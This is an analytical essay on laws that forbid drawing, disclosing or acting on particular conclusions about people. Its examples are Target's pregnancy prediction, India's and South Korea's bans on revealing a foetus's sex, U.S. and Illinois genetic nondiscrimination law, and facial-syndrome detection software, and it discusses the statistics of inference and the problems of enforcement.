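# Legal precedents for prohibiting inferences rather than data collection

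## What it means to forbid an inference

Most privacy law governs how organisations collect information about people, including what they may collect, what they must disclose when doing so and whose consent they need. Other laws prohibit reaching, sharing or acting on a particular conclusion about a person, regardless of how the underlying facts were obtained. India forbids doctors from telling expectant parents the sex of a foetus. United States law forbids health insurers from setting premiums based on a customer's genetic information. American judges instruct jurors not to infer guilt from a defendant's decision not to testify.

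An inference is a conclusion about a person that someone derives from other information, whether or not it is true. A collection rule limits what information an organisation may gather, and with what notice or consent. An inference ban forbids deriving, disclosing or acting on a particular conclusion, whatever the source of the data. Some inference bans, called use bans, forbid only acting on the conclusion, so a company may reach it and keep it but may not let it affect a decision. The distinction matters more now that general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, can draw conclusions about people from ordinary text without anyone asking for them.

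### The Target case

The best-known commercial example comes from Target, an American chain of discount stores. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a New York Times Magazine article, reports that in 2002 two Target marketers asked Andrew Pole, a newly hired statistician, whether he could work out which customers were pregnant, even if those customers did not want Target to know. New parents change their shopping habits, and the marketers wanted to reach them before the birth became a public record and other retailers sent offers too.

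Target already assigned each shopper a code, the Guest ID, whenever it could, and linked it to the shopper's card purchases, coupons, refunds and website visits. It also ran a baby-shower registry where women had willingly entered their due dates. Pole looked at how the registered women's purchases changed as those dates approached. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and more calcium, magnesium and zinc supplements sometime in the first 20 weeks. He used purchases of about 25 products in combination to compute a "pregnancy prediction" score and estimate a due date. He then ran the program on every regular female shopper in the national database, which produced a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

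Even if Target had given all of these women a clear notice that it records what they buy, a woman could have read it, agreed, and bought her lotion with no idea what she was giving away. Solove (2026) writes in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* that shoppers thought they were revealing that they bought soap and lotion, but ended up revealing health data. A more diligent lawyer could not have fixed the notice, since a company often collects data years before anyone thinks of the question it will be used to answer. Keeping quiet also gave a shopper very little protection. Even if she never joined the registry and told nobody, she still got a score, because other women's registry data had linked lotion to pregnancy.

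Some lawyers think existing rules apply more broadly than this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that handles a loan and infers from the customer's name and address that she is a woman in a small town. It argues that the inference is unlawful in itself under India's data protection act, because the customer agreed to loan servicing and nobody told her of any other purpose. India's data protection board has not yet ruled on that reading. If that reading held, a rule about the purpose of collection would prohibit many of the same inferences as an inference ban.

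The Target project is well documented, but other parts of the story have less support. Pole described the project in October 2010 in a keynote at Predictive Analytics World, an industry conference. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reprints an account of the talk by the conference's founder, Eric Siegel. According to *Predictive Analytics World Had the Target Story First* (Abbott Analytics, 2012), which gives the only performance figure, the models added about 30% to the number of women Target already knew were pregnant from the registry or their own disclosure. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccuracies but declined to identify any, and said that it complied with all federal and state laws.

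In the article's famous anecdote, a man walks into a Target store near Minneapolis, furious that his teenage daughter has received coupons for cribs and baby clothes, and later apologises because she turns out to be pregnant. Duhigg got the story from one unnamed employee, and nothing in the article shows that a pregnancy score triggered the mailing. Siegel calls the link unsubstantiated. The data analyst Kaiser Fung, interviewed in Harford's *Big Data* (2014), pointed to all the women who got such coupons and were not pregnant; perhaps everyone on the mailing list got them. The article's "87 percent chance" of pregnancy refers to an invented shopper an employee used as an illustration.

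The anecdote has become more definite in retelling. Within two weeks, Justia Verdict's *Should Target Tell Your Loved Ones You Are Pregnant, Or Should You?* (2012) had the father discovering the pregnancy because of the coupons. *The CCPA, "Inferences Drawn," and Federal Preemption* (Blanke, 2022) has Target mailing the girl a letter of congratulation. In Duhigg's article, that letter is a hypothetical example Pole gives of the kind of thing that would make customers uncomfortable. The anecdote is therefore poor evidence of how accurate the score was. The legal problem remains without it, because Target did compute and use the score.

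### Five steps at which a law can act

A legislature that wanted to stop Target could have intervened at any of five steps.

| Step | At Target | What a violation looks like | What evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Tying purchases to a Guest ID | An organisation takes information that the law puts off limits, or skips the required notice or consent | Forms, notices, consent logs, database fields |
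| Deriving a conclusion | Computing the pregnancy score | Someone runs the test or the calculation, or simply reasons to the answer | Code or test results, if any exist; nothing at all if the reasoning happens in someone's head |
| Recording it | Keeping the list of likely pregnant women | A file contains the conclusion | The entry itself, for anyone with the power to inspect the file |
| Telling someone | Handing the list to the marketers | One party communicates the conclusion to another | A recipient who can testify, and often a document |
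| Acting on it | Mailing the coupons | A decision turns on the conclusion | The decision, and a pattern across many decisions; the reason stays open to dispute |

Deriving an inference leaves the least evidence. A regulator can detect it from outside only when it depends on something visible, such as special equipment or a licensed professional. Otherwise, someone has to inspect the company's systems or an insider has to disclose it. The public learned of Target's pregnancy-prediction score because the statistician who built it described it in a talk and then an interview.

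Recording an inference leaves an entry, but Blanke warns that an entry in a customer's profile can look just like a fact the company collected, unless the profile marks which is which. Ordinary rights to correct a file are also poorly suited to inferences, because correcting the facts does not help someone who disputes only the conclusion drawn from them. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a job applicant who accepts that an employer has her work history right but rejects the employer's reading of it as a sign of poor integrity.

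Acting on an inference leaves many records but little proof of motive. A refused applicant knows about the refusal but can only guess at the reason. The decision-maker may also have relied on a proxy, which is permitted information that correlates with a forbidden trait, as postcode does with race. Proof then usually requires comparing many decisions to see whether the forbidden trait explains the differences. Target made even the action hard to notice, and a customer who doesn't know she has been singled out has no reason to complain. An executive told Duhigg that after some women reacted badly to the baby offers, the company put a lawn mower next to the nappies and wineglasses next to the infant clothes so that the selection looked random.

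### How much ordinary data gives away

Target did not make its data or results public. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) provided the early public demonstration. It studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles and Likes (endorsements of pages, brands and bands) through an app called myPersonality. The researchers built a grid of who had liked which of 55,814 items, compressed it into 100 statistical components (fewer for some traits), and fitted simple regression models to predict each trait. They tested each model on people whose data had not been used to fit it.

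The models distinguished African American from white users in 95% of cases, men from women in 93%, gay from straight men in 88%, Democrats from Republicans in 85%, Christians from Muslims in 82%, and gay from straight women in 75%. The weakest result was 60%, where chance would give 50%, for whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21. Few predictions relied on obvious giveaways. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the models used weaker and more popular signals, such as liking Britney Spears.

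Each of these percentages is the chance that the model ranks two users in the right order when one is chosen at random from each group. Solove instead reports the 95% figure as the rate at which the researchers could correctly identify people's race. The two quantities differ because the pairing test guarantees that exactly one of the two users has the trait. A company looking at a single customer's file has no such guarantee, which matters a great deal if the trait is rare.

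Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, work through the arithmetic. Let $p$ be the share of people who have the trait, $\alpha$ the share of those people whom a classifier labels correctly, and $\beta$ the share of everyone else whom it labels correctly. The chance that a flagged person really has the trait is

$$\frac{p\alpha}{p\alpha + (1-p)(1-\beta)}$$

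If 40 of 1,000 people have the trait, a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of those with it and 90% of those without it will flag 36 of the 40 and 96 of the other 960. Only 27% of the 132 people it flags have the trait. Even if it flagged all 40, it would have to correctly classify roughly 96% of the others for a flagged person to be more likely than not to have the trait.

The Facebook result for gay men looks even weaker when treated this way. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width (a simplification), 88% in the pairing test corresponds to a cut-off that classifies about 80% of each group correctly. The researchers labelled 4.3% of the men in their sample as gay. At that rate, only about 15% of the men the model flagged would be gay. The same caution applies to a later study of facial photographs, which Kosinski also co-wrote. The Economist's *Advances in AI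 are used to spot signs of sexuality* noted that the study's 91% figure applied only where one of the two men was known to be gay.

*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) is right to treat the claim that any data will reveal any secret as a belief that needs evidence. But an inference can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. Going from 4 in 100 correct to 27 in 100 is nearly a sevenfold improvement, which is enough for a retailer deciding where to send coupons. A wrong inference can also do harm. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* (Cofone, 2026) points out that an abuser can use a mistaken conclusion about someone's abortion history or HIV status against them even though it is false. An inference ban that covered only true conclusions would not protect the 96 people who were wrongly flagged.

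### The case for inference bans, and two doubts

Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, gave the name "inference economy" to organisations' use of machine learning to turn innocuous data into predictions. Organisations apply patterns found in some people's data to others who may never have been in the dataset. Individuals cannot tell which of their data need protecting, and control over "your" data matters less once a company can trade in "information that might be about you". She proposes regulating the relationships between the organisations that collect data, those that process it and the people affected, which is a broader remedy than a list of forbidden inferences.

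Her diagnosis still supports an argument for such a list. Sensitive conclusions can be drawn from countless kinds of data, and every new dataset adds more, but there are comparatively few conclusions that a society wants to keep certain parties from drawing. If a legislature stops retailers from recording lotion purchases, they can still infer pregnancy from purchases of zinc supplements, so it has to ban recording those too. A ban on pregnancy scores would cover both. Cofone similarly objects that rights to opt out and to delete regulate transactions in data, when the harm comes from producing knowledge. If one woman deletes her whole purchase history, the model will still predict pregnancy just as well for the next woman.

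Such a ban might be unenforceable, because people do not report violations they don't know about. Cofone stresses that individuals cannot observe the inferences companies draw about them. Target's experience supports this. Siegel recalls scanning the audience for a reaction when Pole described the company's pregnancy project, and seeing none. Duhigg's article caused an outcry more than a year later. A ban on telling people an inference or acting on it would be easier to enforce, because those acts leave evidence. It would help more with a doctor who tells a patient something than with a retailer that has learned to disguise its coupons.

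The other doubt is that forbidding inferences may mean forbidding knowledge. Paul Ohm, an American law professor, suggested regulating inferences in a 2011 interview, and Technology Liberation Front soon criticized the idea in *The Problem with Paul Ohm's Suggestion to Regulate Inferences to Protect Privacy* (2011). A decade later, Ohm (2021) conceded in *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, a review of Solow-Niederman's article, that the line between harm and intellectual exploration is thin, because inference is also part of science. Gigerenzer (2017), in *Can search engine data save lives from pancreatic cancer?*, discusses Microsoft researchers who reported that they could identify 5% to 15% of pancreatic cancer cases from people's search histories, with at most one false alarm per 10,000 people. These figures don't establish whether the method would save lives. But like Target's method,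 it draws an intimate health conclusion from data that people gave up for another purpose, so a general ban on health inferences would stop both.

Aggarwal (2024) would restrict harmful uses of data rather than inferences themselves, to preserve the future benefits of inferences. A ban on use would have prevented Target's coupon campaign but left the score in place. That is enough if the wrong was the campaign, but if the wrong was that the company knew at all, only a ban on deriving the score would have helped. Such a ban is the hardest kind to police and forbids the most knowledge.

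## Bans on determining the sex of a foetus

Since the 1990s, India has tried to ban people from inferring the sex of a foetus, although inference is the hardest step to police. A sonographer (whoever operates the scanner) may use ultrasound to date a pregnancy, count the foetuses or look for a malformed spine. By the middle of pregnancy, the same images usually show whether the foetus is male or female, but Indian law forbids drawing that conclusion from them.

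Bans on determining the sex of a foetus are among the clearest examples of a ban on inference. A rule against collecting the data would not work, because a scan that checks a foetus for abnormalities will often show its sex too. Requiring the parents' consent would not work either, because legislators wanted to keep the information from the parents who most want it.

The legislators were responding to the abortion of female foetuses. Nandi and Deolalikar (2013), in *Does a Legal Ban on Sex-Selective Abortions Improve Child Sex Ratios?*, recount that India legalised abortion on limited medical grounds in 1971 and that doctors began using amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the foetus, in 1975. The test was meant to detect abnormalities, but it also revealed sex, and private clinics soon sold it for that purpose. The government stopped public hospitals from determining sex in 1978, but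 private clinics could continue. The western state of Maharashtra banned the practice in both public and private facilities in 1988. Estimates of the number of female foetuses aborted each year ranged from 50,000 to over 500,000, though demographers disputed the higher figures.

### What the Indian Act forbids

India's national statute is the *Pre-Conception & Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act, 1994*. It took effect in 1996, and amendments in 2003 extended it to sex selection before conception and to the sale of scanning machines.

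Section 4 permits prenatal diagnosis only to detect chromosomal abnormalities, genetic metabolic diseases, inherited blood disorders, sex-linked diseases, congenital anomalies and any other condition a central supervisory board adds. The practitioner must also record a reason, such as the woman being over 35, having had two or more miscarriages, or having a family history of genetic disease. Section 4 alone would rule out most routine scans, but the official form for ultrasound lists 23 acceptable reasons, including estimating the age of the foetus and checking the position of the placenta, so an ordinary antenatal scan is easy to justify.

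Section 6 forbids anyone to conduct a prenatal technique "for the purpose of determining the sex of a foetus". Because the ban depends on the purpose of the procedure, it is not clear that a sonographer who happens to notice the sex while examining the kidneys has broken it.

Section 5 forbids telling anyone the sex of a foetus "by words, signs or in any other manner", which includes a nod or a code word. The original 1994 wording, reproduced by Indian Kanoon, only barred the person conducting the procedure from telling the pregnant woman or her relatives. The current version bars anyone from telling anyone, so a receptionist who passes on the result also commits an offence. A doctor may still determine sex to diagnose a sex-linked disease such as haemophilia, but section 5 has no matching exception for telling the parents.

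Section 22 bans advertising for sex determination by any method, scientific or not, including on the internet. It defines advertisements to include those made with light, sound, smoke or gas.

A doctor or clinic owner who breaks any part of the Act, or the rules made under it, faces up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 10,000 rupees. For a repeat offence, the maximum rises to five years and 50,000 rupees. The state medical council can suspend a doctor's registration once a court frames charges. On conviction, it strikes the doctor off for five years, and permanently after another offence. Anyone who seeks the service also faces prison, with larger fines than the doctor's. The Act exempts a woman who was compelled to take the test, and section 24 requires courts to presume that her husband or another relative compelled her unless someone proves otherwise. This presumption should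 make it safer for a woman to testify.

### Enforcement through machines and forms

Nobody can observe a sonographer silently inferring the sex of a foetus, so the Act regulates the equipment needed to make the inference. Any place with a machine that can show the sex of a foetus must register, including a vehicle carrying a portable scanner, and nobody may sell such a machine to an unregistered buyer. Officials can inspect a clinic's records, search its premises, seize its equipment and suspend its registration.

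They also rely on Form F, which a clinic must complete for each scan of a pregnant woman. The current version, which appears in full in the Supreme Court of India's *Dr. Ramesh versus State of Maharashtra & Anr* (2026), has fields for the woman's name and address, who referred her, the reason for the scan, the result and the person who received it. It also has fields for the number and ages of her living sons and daughters, which an inspector could presumably use to look for clinics that see an unusual number of women with daughters and no sons.

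The form ends with two declarations. The woman declares that she does not want to know the sex of her foetus, and the doctor declares, "I have neither detected nor disclosed the sex of her fetus". The doctor's declaration goes further than section 6. A sonographer who noticed the sex while examining the kidneys cannot truthfully sign it, even if the examination was lawful and nobody else learns what it showed.

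Doctors also risk liability if they leave the form incomplete. Under section 4, any deficiency or inaccuracy in the record of an ultrasound counts as a breach of section 5 or section 6 unless the person who did the scan proves otherwise. An official who finds a blank box therefore does not need to find a patient who learned the sex of her child. The doctor must prove that no violation occurred, which is hard for the same reason that a violation is difficult to prove.

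The Federation of Obstetrics and Gynaecological Societies of India challenged this arrangement, asking the Supreme Court to treat clerical mistakes separately from sex determination. In 2019 the court refused, upheld the presumption and the penalties, and made the complete contents of Form F mandatory. It held that poor record-keeping was a "springboard for commission of offence of foeticide, not just a clerical error". The judges reasoned that records are often the only way to check that a clinic is not determining sex, so weakening the duty to keep them would defeat the Act.

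The judges were probably right that the Act would be close to unenforceable without the presumption. But a defective form is weak evidence that a doctor illegally determined the sex of a foetus. A doctor who reveals the sex for money has a strong reason to keep perfect paperwork, while a careless doctor who never reveals it will leave boxes blank. Inspectors who work from the forms will therefore tend to catch the careless doctor.

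The 2026 case began in March 2016, when officials in Maharashtra suspended Dr Ramesh's sonography centre and seized its machine. A prosecution followed in April. Ramesh argued that the errors in the forms were technical and unintended, and that keeping the records was the hospital staff's job. Ramesh had the machine and the registration back by the time the Supreme Court of India ruled in June 2026, ten years after the magistrate opened the case. The court followed its 2019 ruling and decided only that the trial could proceed. Its judgment concerns errors and blanks in Form F and describes no patient who learned the sex of a foetus.

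Telling someone the sex of a foetus creates a possible witness, but that person usually wanted to know and has no reason to complain. Officials therefore sometimes recruit witnesses. Delhi's government pays informers up to 50,000 rupees for a useful tip about an illegal clinic, and pays a pregnant woman up to 150,000 rupees to act as a decoy patient.

### Extending the ban to search engines

In 2008 Sabu Mathew George, a campaigner against sex selection, asked India's Supreme Court to apply the advertising ban online. His petition named Google, Yahoo and Microsoft (Supreme Court of India, 2017). He asked for orders to block offending websites, stop the promotion of sex selection and display the court's directions on the front page of each search engine.

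The court's first orders stayed close to the statute. An interim order, summarised in Supreme Court Cases' *Sabu Mathew George v. Union of India & Ors*, barred the three companies from carrying or sponsoring advertisements that broke section 22 and required them to withdraw any they already carried. In November 2016 the court ordered the government to set up an agency to have such advertisements removed. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Public Notice* assigns that job to the National Institute of Health and Family Welfare. In February 2017 the court also ordered each company to appoint an in-house expert body, according to the ministry's statement to parliament, *Pre-Natal Sex Determination* (2018).

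Meanwhile the case moved from advertisements to searches. The government asked the companies whether they would show a warning above the results when a user in India searched for sex determination, and whether they would stop auto-complete from suggesting such searches. The case then turned to what the court called the "doctrine of auto block". WILMap's *Sabu Mathew George vs. Union of India*, an entry in a Stanford database on the liability of internet companies, describes a list of roughly 40 search terms for the companies to block automatically. They answered that they removed material when notified of it. According to Supreme Court Cases, the court rejected that approach and held that the companies had to apply the block themselves within a reasonable time.

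Blocking searches covers much more than blocking advertisements. Proposed keywords quoted by Indian Kanoon include "scientific sex determination" and "sex selection". The second phrase is part of the Act's title, so a filter that matched it literally would stop users from looking up the law. WILMap reports concerns about free speech and the loss of legitimate information. Each extension also moved enforcement further from the inference, since Parliament banned the inference first and then advertising for services that provide it, while the court's list affected people who only typed words about it.

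### Convictions and births

There have been few convictions under the Act. The 2019 judgment listed 586 convictions out of 4,202 registered cases, or about 14%, in the 24 years since parliament passed the Act, in a country with more than 20 million births a year. Even those figures overstate how often prosecutors proved the forbidden act. A faulty record can be an offence in itself, so the total does not show how many of the 586 convictions involved telling someone the sex of a foetus.

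Census figures seemed to show that the Act, which had led to few convictions, had not deterred people either. The number of girls per 1,000 boys among Indian children up to the age of six fell from 945 in 1991 to 927 in 2001 and 919 in 2011. Nandi and Deolalikar asked whether it would have fallen further without the law.

Their comparison uses Maharashtra's early start. The state had its own ban from 1988, so the national Act changed little there in 1996, while it brought a new ban to most other states. The researchers matched villages and towns across the 1991 and 2001 censuses and compared the change in Maharashtra with the change elsewhere. Their main rural sample took villages from districts on both sides of the state border but left out the sub-districts touching it, so that couples could not easily cross over for a test. In those villages the ratio fell from 965.1 to 938.5 in Maharashtra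 and from 989.0 to 982.2 outside it. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two changes:

$$(982.2 - 989.0) - (938.5 - 965.1) = 19.8$$

That is about 20 more girls per 1,000 boys than the comparison suggests there would have been without the Act. The researchers then adjusted for literacy, caste, farmland, schools, clinics, roads and similar factors.

| Places compared | Change in Maharashtra | Change elsewhere | Estimated effect after adjustment |
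|---|---|---|---|
| Villages in sub-districts on the border | −20.3 | −13.5 | 13.1, not statistically significant |
| Villages in border districts, away from the border | −26.6 | −6.8 | 19.9, significant at the 10% level |
| Towns across the country | −40.9 | −28.7 | 13.9, significant at the 5% level |

In other rural samples, the estimated effect ranged from 13.7 to 26.4 more girls per 1,000 boys. In three smaller samples of towns, the researchers found no effect they could distinguish from chance. They conclude that the Act raised the ratio by 14 to 26 girls per 1,000 boys, and that at least 106,000 more girls were alive in the rural areas it newly covered.

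This is better evidence than the national trend, but it depends heavily on Maharashtra being a good guide to what would have happened elsewhere without the Act. Maharashtra had a ban throughout the decade, and its ratio fell faster than its neighbours' did. Nandi and Deolalikar conclude that the neighbours did better because their ban was new, but sex selection may have been spreading faster in Maharashtra for some other reason. They adjust for doctors and public clinics but not for the number of ultrasound machines nearby. They also checked whether the two groups had been moving in parallel before the Act, and concede that the evidence is "not fully conclusive". They attribute the weak result at the border to couples crossing over for tests, which is plausible, but a law with no effect would produce the same result.

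Later work using data on individual births from a national household survey also found that births became more likely to be girls after the ban. So the Act probably prevented some sex-selective abortions, though it is quite uncertain how many.

India's sex ratio at birth has improved more recently. The Supreme Court of India cites official data showing 896 girls born per 1,000 boys in 2015–17 and 918 in 2022–24, against a natural level of around 950 or higher. The court partly credits enforcement of the Act. Its judgment also lists some twenty government schemes that support girls, from savings accounts to school grants, and the figures do not show how much of the improvement is due to these schemes rather than to the Act.

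Parents still preferred sons under the ban. International Economic Association's *Banning sex-selective abortion has unintended effects on the health and education* reports that exposure to the ban raised child mortality by 25% in families whose first child was a girl, where the pressure to have a son next is strongest, compared with families whose first child was a boy. Mothers with a firstborn girl also made fewer antenatal visits, breastfed for less time and got fewer vaccines for themselves and their children. These families had more children, apparently because they kept trying for a son. Dasgupta and Sharma's *How does a ban on sex-selective abortions affect child health?* describes the same mechanism in theory, with each child getting a smaller share of the family's resources and an unwanted daughter possibly getting less than her brothers. Nandi and Deolalikar's figure already accounts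 for part of this harm because they counted surviving children, not births.

### South Korea's repeal

South Korea banned doctors from revealing the sex of a foetus in 1987. In 1990, 116.5 boys were born there for every 100 girls, or about 858 girls per 1,000 boys, which is lower than any of the recent Indian figures. By 2022 the ratio had risen to about 955 girls per 1,000 boys, which is within the natural range.

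In 2008, South Korea's Constitutional Court held that a ban on disclosure covering the whole of pregnancy went too far, since few women would have an abortion near the end. The legislature then let doctors tell parents the sex after 32 weeks. In February 2024, the court struck down the remaining ban. The majority reasoned that son preference had faded and that parents naturally want to know their child's sex. It in effect preferred a ban on using the information, reasoning that a state worried about sex-selective abortion should regulate the abortion rather than the disclosure.

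The ban may not have caused the recovery in the sex ratio. Nandi and Deolalikar cite earlier research by Park and Cho that credits restrictions South Korea placed on the tests in 1990. But the ratio was nearly as skewed in 1994 as in 1990, and the recovery came alongside large changes in women's education, work and legal standing. In 2024 the ban still denied parents information about their own child, although hardly anyone was causing the harm it was meant to prevent. Even if the ban did little, the case shows that an inference ban can lose its justification when the conduct it targets becomes rare.

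### Blood tests, and scans read outside the clinic

China also forbids determining the sex of a foetus without a medical reason, under a 1994 law on maternal and infant health. Brokers evaded the ban by collecting pregnant women's blood on the mainland and sending it to Hong Kong, where laboratories could lawfully test it. The blood contains fragments of DNA from the placenta, and a laboratory that finds pieces of a Y chromosome can infer that the woman is carrying a boy, often within the first trimester. Registering every scanner in China would not have stopped this trade, so the authorities had to look for brokers, couriers and vials of blood instead.

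On paper, India's Act covers blood tests, because its definition of a prenatal diagnostic test includes the analysis of a pregnant woman's blood. Laboratories in India that do this work must register, but the Act cannot impose that requirement on laboratories abroad. Blood tests also work earlier in pregnancy than ultrasound usually does, which leaves more time for an abortion.

Software that reads scan images would raise a different question under the Act. Suppose a clinic does a lawful scan, completes Form F correctly and gives the woman a picture, which she later uploads to an app or chatbot that tells her the sex. Section 6 forbids conducting a prenatal technique to determine sex, and it is doubtful that interpreting an existing picture counts as conducting one. Section 5 fits better because it forbids any person to communicate the sex in any manner, and the Act elsewhere makes companies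 liable for offences. A prosecutor could argue that the company behind the software had communicated the sex.

Proving it would be harder. The app's operator needs no ultrasound machine or medical licence and does not fill in Form F. Officials could forbid clinics to hand over revealing images, though this would make it harder for patients to get a second opinion. They could also order the operator to block questions about the foetus's sex, as the Supreme Court did with the search engines. A search engine can match a query against a list of phrases, but such a list would not catch the question of a woman who uploads a scan and asks whether everything looks normal.

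## Genetic nondiscrimination laws

India's Act is meant to keep a conclusion from everyone, including the woman whose scan would reveal it. Genetic nondiscrimination laws let people learn whatever a test can show about their own genes, but bar certain insurers and employers from asking for the result or acting on it. Legislators want people to take these tests. A woman who tests positive for a harmful BRCA1 variant, which raises the risk of breast cancer, can arrange more frequent screening. But a woman may refuse the test if she thinks she could lose a job because of the result.

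The U.S. Congress gave this reason when it passed the *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* (GINA). It also cited past abuses. Indiana passed the first law to sterilise people with supposed genetic defects in 1907, and most other states followed. In the early 1970s some states required African Americans to be screened for sickle cell anaemia. Later, Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory carried out pre-employment genetic screening.

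### What GINA forbids

Title I of the Act binds health insurers, group health plans and sellers of Medigap, the private policies that top up the federal Medicare programme. They may not use genetic information to set premiums or decide who is eligible. They also may not require customers to take a genetic test, or request or buy genetic information for underwriting (deciding whom to cover and at what price). The Act does not cover life, disability or long-term-care insurance. Unless state law forbids it, a life insurer can ask the woman with the BRCA1 variant for her result and turn her down because of it.

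Title II prohibits employers from firing, refusing to hire or otherwise disadvantaging anyone because of genetic information. It also prohibits them from requesting, requiring or purchasing that information.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title II, explains in its *Regulations Under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* (2010) that Congress banned the use of genetic information and also restricted its acquisition so that people would not be afraid to take a genetic test or join a research study. An employer that knows about a worker's genes and ignores them does the worker no obvious harm, but patients can't check what an employer does with a result, so they have more reason to trust a rule that keeps the result out of the employer's files. A ban on asking is also much easier to enforce, because a worker can keep a copy of a form with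 a question about her mother's cancer.

The ban on asking has six exceptions. One covers inadvertent requests for family medical history, as when a manager asks how an employee's mother is and hears that she has cancer. Another lets employers buy newspapers, books and other publicly available documents that contain family medical history, though not medical databases or court records. The other four cover wellness programmes, medical leave, monitoring for toxic exposure and forensic laboratories. All six apply only to acquiring the information. An employer may read in an obituary that an employee's father died of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, but it still may not consider that when deciding on a promotion.

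The Act defines genetic information as a person's own test results, the test results of relatives, and any disease in a relative as distant as a first cousin's child. Congress included family history in the ban because employers could use it "as a surrogate for a genetic trait", according to a Senate report quoted by the EEOC. For example, the child of someone with Huntington's has a 50% chance of inheriting the variant, which an employer could work out without a genetic test.

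Business groups asked the EEOC to count only "inheritable" diseases, so that a relative's flu would not qualify. The EEOC refused, partly because its investigators would have had to decide which diseases have a genetic basis. The definition also includes an adopted child's illness because an employer might worry about the cost of insuring the family, even though the illness provides no information about the parent's genes.

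### A DNA test with no medical content

In 2012 someone began defecating in a warehouse where Atlas Logistics stored groceries. The company's loss prevention manager compared work schedules with the incidents and drew up a list of suspects. Two of them, Jack Lowe and Dennis Reynolds, gave cheek swabs, which a laboratory compared with DNA from the faeces. Neither man matched, and both sued under GINA.

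In *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics Group Retail Services* (2015), a federal judge in Georgia rejected Atlas's argument that the Act covers only information about a person's propensity for disease. Atlas's laboratory had measured the spaces between genes at about 20 sites, which can identify a person but cannot predict illness. The Act defines a genetic test as an analysis of DNA, RNA, chromosomes, proteins or metabolites that detects genotypes, mutations or chromosomal changes, and this analysis detected genotypes. The judge noted that Congress had written an exception for forensic laboratories that test their staff's DNA to detect contamination of samples, which would be unnecessary if the Act did not cover identity tests. Congress also did not adopt a definition proposed by the FBI that was limited to disease-related genotypes.

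A jury then awarded the men $2.2 million, according to Fisher Phillips' *The Case of GINA and the Devious Defecator*. GINA's limits on damages come from an older civil rights statute, which allows at most $300,000 per person even against the largest employers, so the men probably could not collect most of the award.

Atlas lost because its laboratory analysed DNA, even though the company drew no conclusion about anyone's health and the results cleared both men. In this respect GINA works like a collection rule, which makes it easy to apply but leaves a gap when a company reaches a genetic conclusion without using DNA.

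### Illinois and the question on the form

Illinois has had a Genetic Information Privacy Act since 1998. It also bars employers from asking about family medical history, and it lets individuals sue for fixed sums. Bloomberg Tax's *Avoid Illinois Genetic Privacy Lawsuits With Training, Consent* (2026) puts these at $2,500 if the employer was negligent and $15,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally.

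Hardly anyone used the law against employers for 25 years. Faegre Drinker's *Employers Beware Sudden Spike in Class Actions* (2023) counted two class actions in 2021, none in 2022 and at least 20 in eight months of 2023. The Chicago Business Litigation Lawyer Blog cited industry counts totaling more than 50 for 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Genetic Privacy Suits Rise as Employers Probe Medical Histories* (2024) found at least 30 since 2023 but searched only federal dockets, so it would have missed cases that stayed in state court.

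Many of these cases concern pre-employment medical examinations in which a clinic asks applicants about diseases in their family. The clinic may have asked every applicant this question for years, so a lawyer can seek $15,000 for each of them. GINA forbids the same question, but seven years after Congress passed it, the judge in Lowe remarked that few courts had had occasion to address the law.

Employers have begun to win some of the Illinois cases. *AbbVie Defeats Genetic Privacy Class Action* (Maatman, Zmick and Ryan, 2026) describes a March 2026 ruling in favour of AbbVie, a drug company. The judge held that a request for an applicant's family history was not a condition of employment. The applicant never answered the question, so AbbVie had no family history from which to infer anything. As with India's Form F, the filing counts measure faulty paperwork, not how often employers drew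 forbidden conclusions.

### Conditions inferred from a face

Between 30% and 40% of genetic disorders come with recognisable facial features, which clinical geneticists have long used as clues. In *DeepGestalt*, a preprint that preceded a 2019 journal article, Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues (2018) described software that looks for these clues in ordinary photographs. They trained it on more than 26,000 patient cases. Across more than 215 syndromes, it included the correct one among its ten suggestions 91% of the time, and it outperformed clinicians in three experiments. The software became part of Face2Gene, a service for healthcare providers. *Workflow analysis and evaluation of a next-generation phenotyping tool* cites the maker's claim that 2,000 clinics use it.

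Newer systems cover more disorders. Hustinx, Kaffiné and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Evidence Aggregation for Robust Facial Phenotype Retrieval*, used 15,381 portraits of patients with 710 disorders. Their system converts each portrait into a list of numbers, so that patients with the same disorder tend to have similar lists. It compares a new face with those of individual diagnosed patients and with the average for each disorder, then ranks all the disorders by similarity. The correct disorder ranked first 48.8% of the time if it was in the training data and 23.8% if it was not. For patients with several photographs and a disorder in the training data, combining the evidence raised the rate of correct first rankings from 46.1% to 60.9%. Someone browsing a social media profile would often have several photographs to use.

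Everyone in these tests had a diagnosed disorder, which is not true of job applicants. If 1 applicant in 1,000 has a syndrome, software that correctly classifies 90% of people with it and 90% of people without it would be wrong about more than 99% of the people it flags, but an employer could still reject all of them.

General-purpose models have so far done badly at diagnosing rare genetic diseases from photographs of faces. In *Diagnosing Rare Genetic Diseases From Facial Images Using Visual Prompting*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models to list 50 possible diagnoses for each face. With unaltered photographs of the better-represented diseases, the lists included the correct diagnosis 15% to 16% of the time, compared with 12% for a random list, a difference that could be due to chance. For the rarest diseases, the random list did better than all three models. The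 models also gave largely the same answers when the researchers swapped in another patient's photograph. These were fairly small models with their reasoning mode switched off, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest closed models can do.

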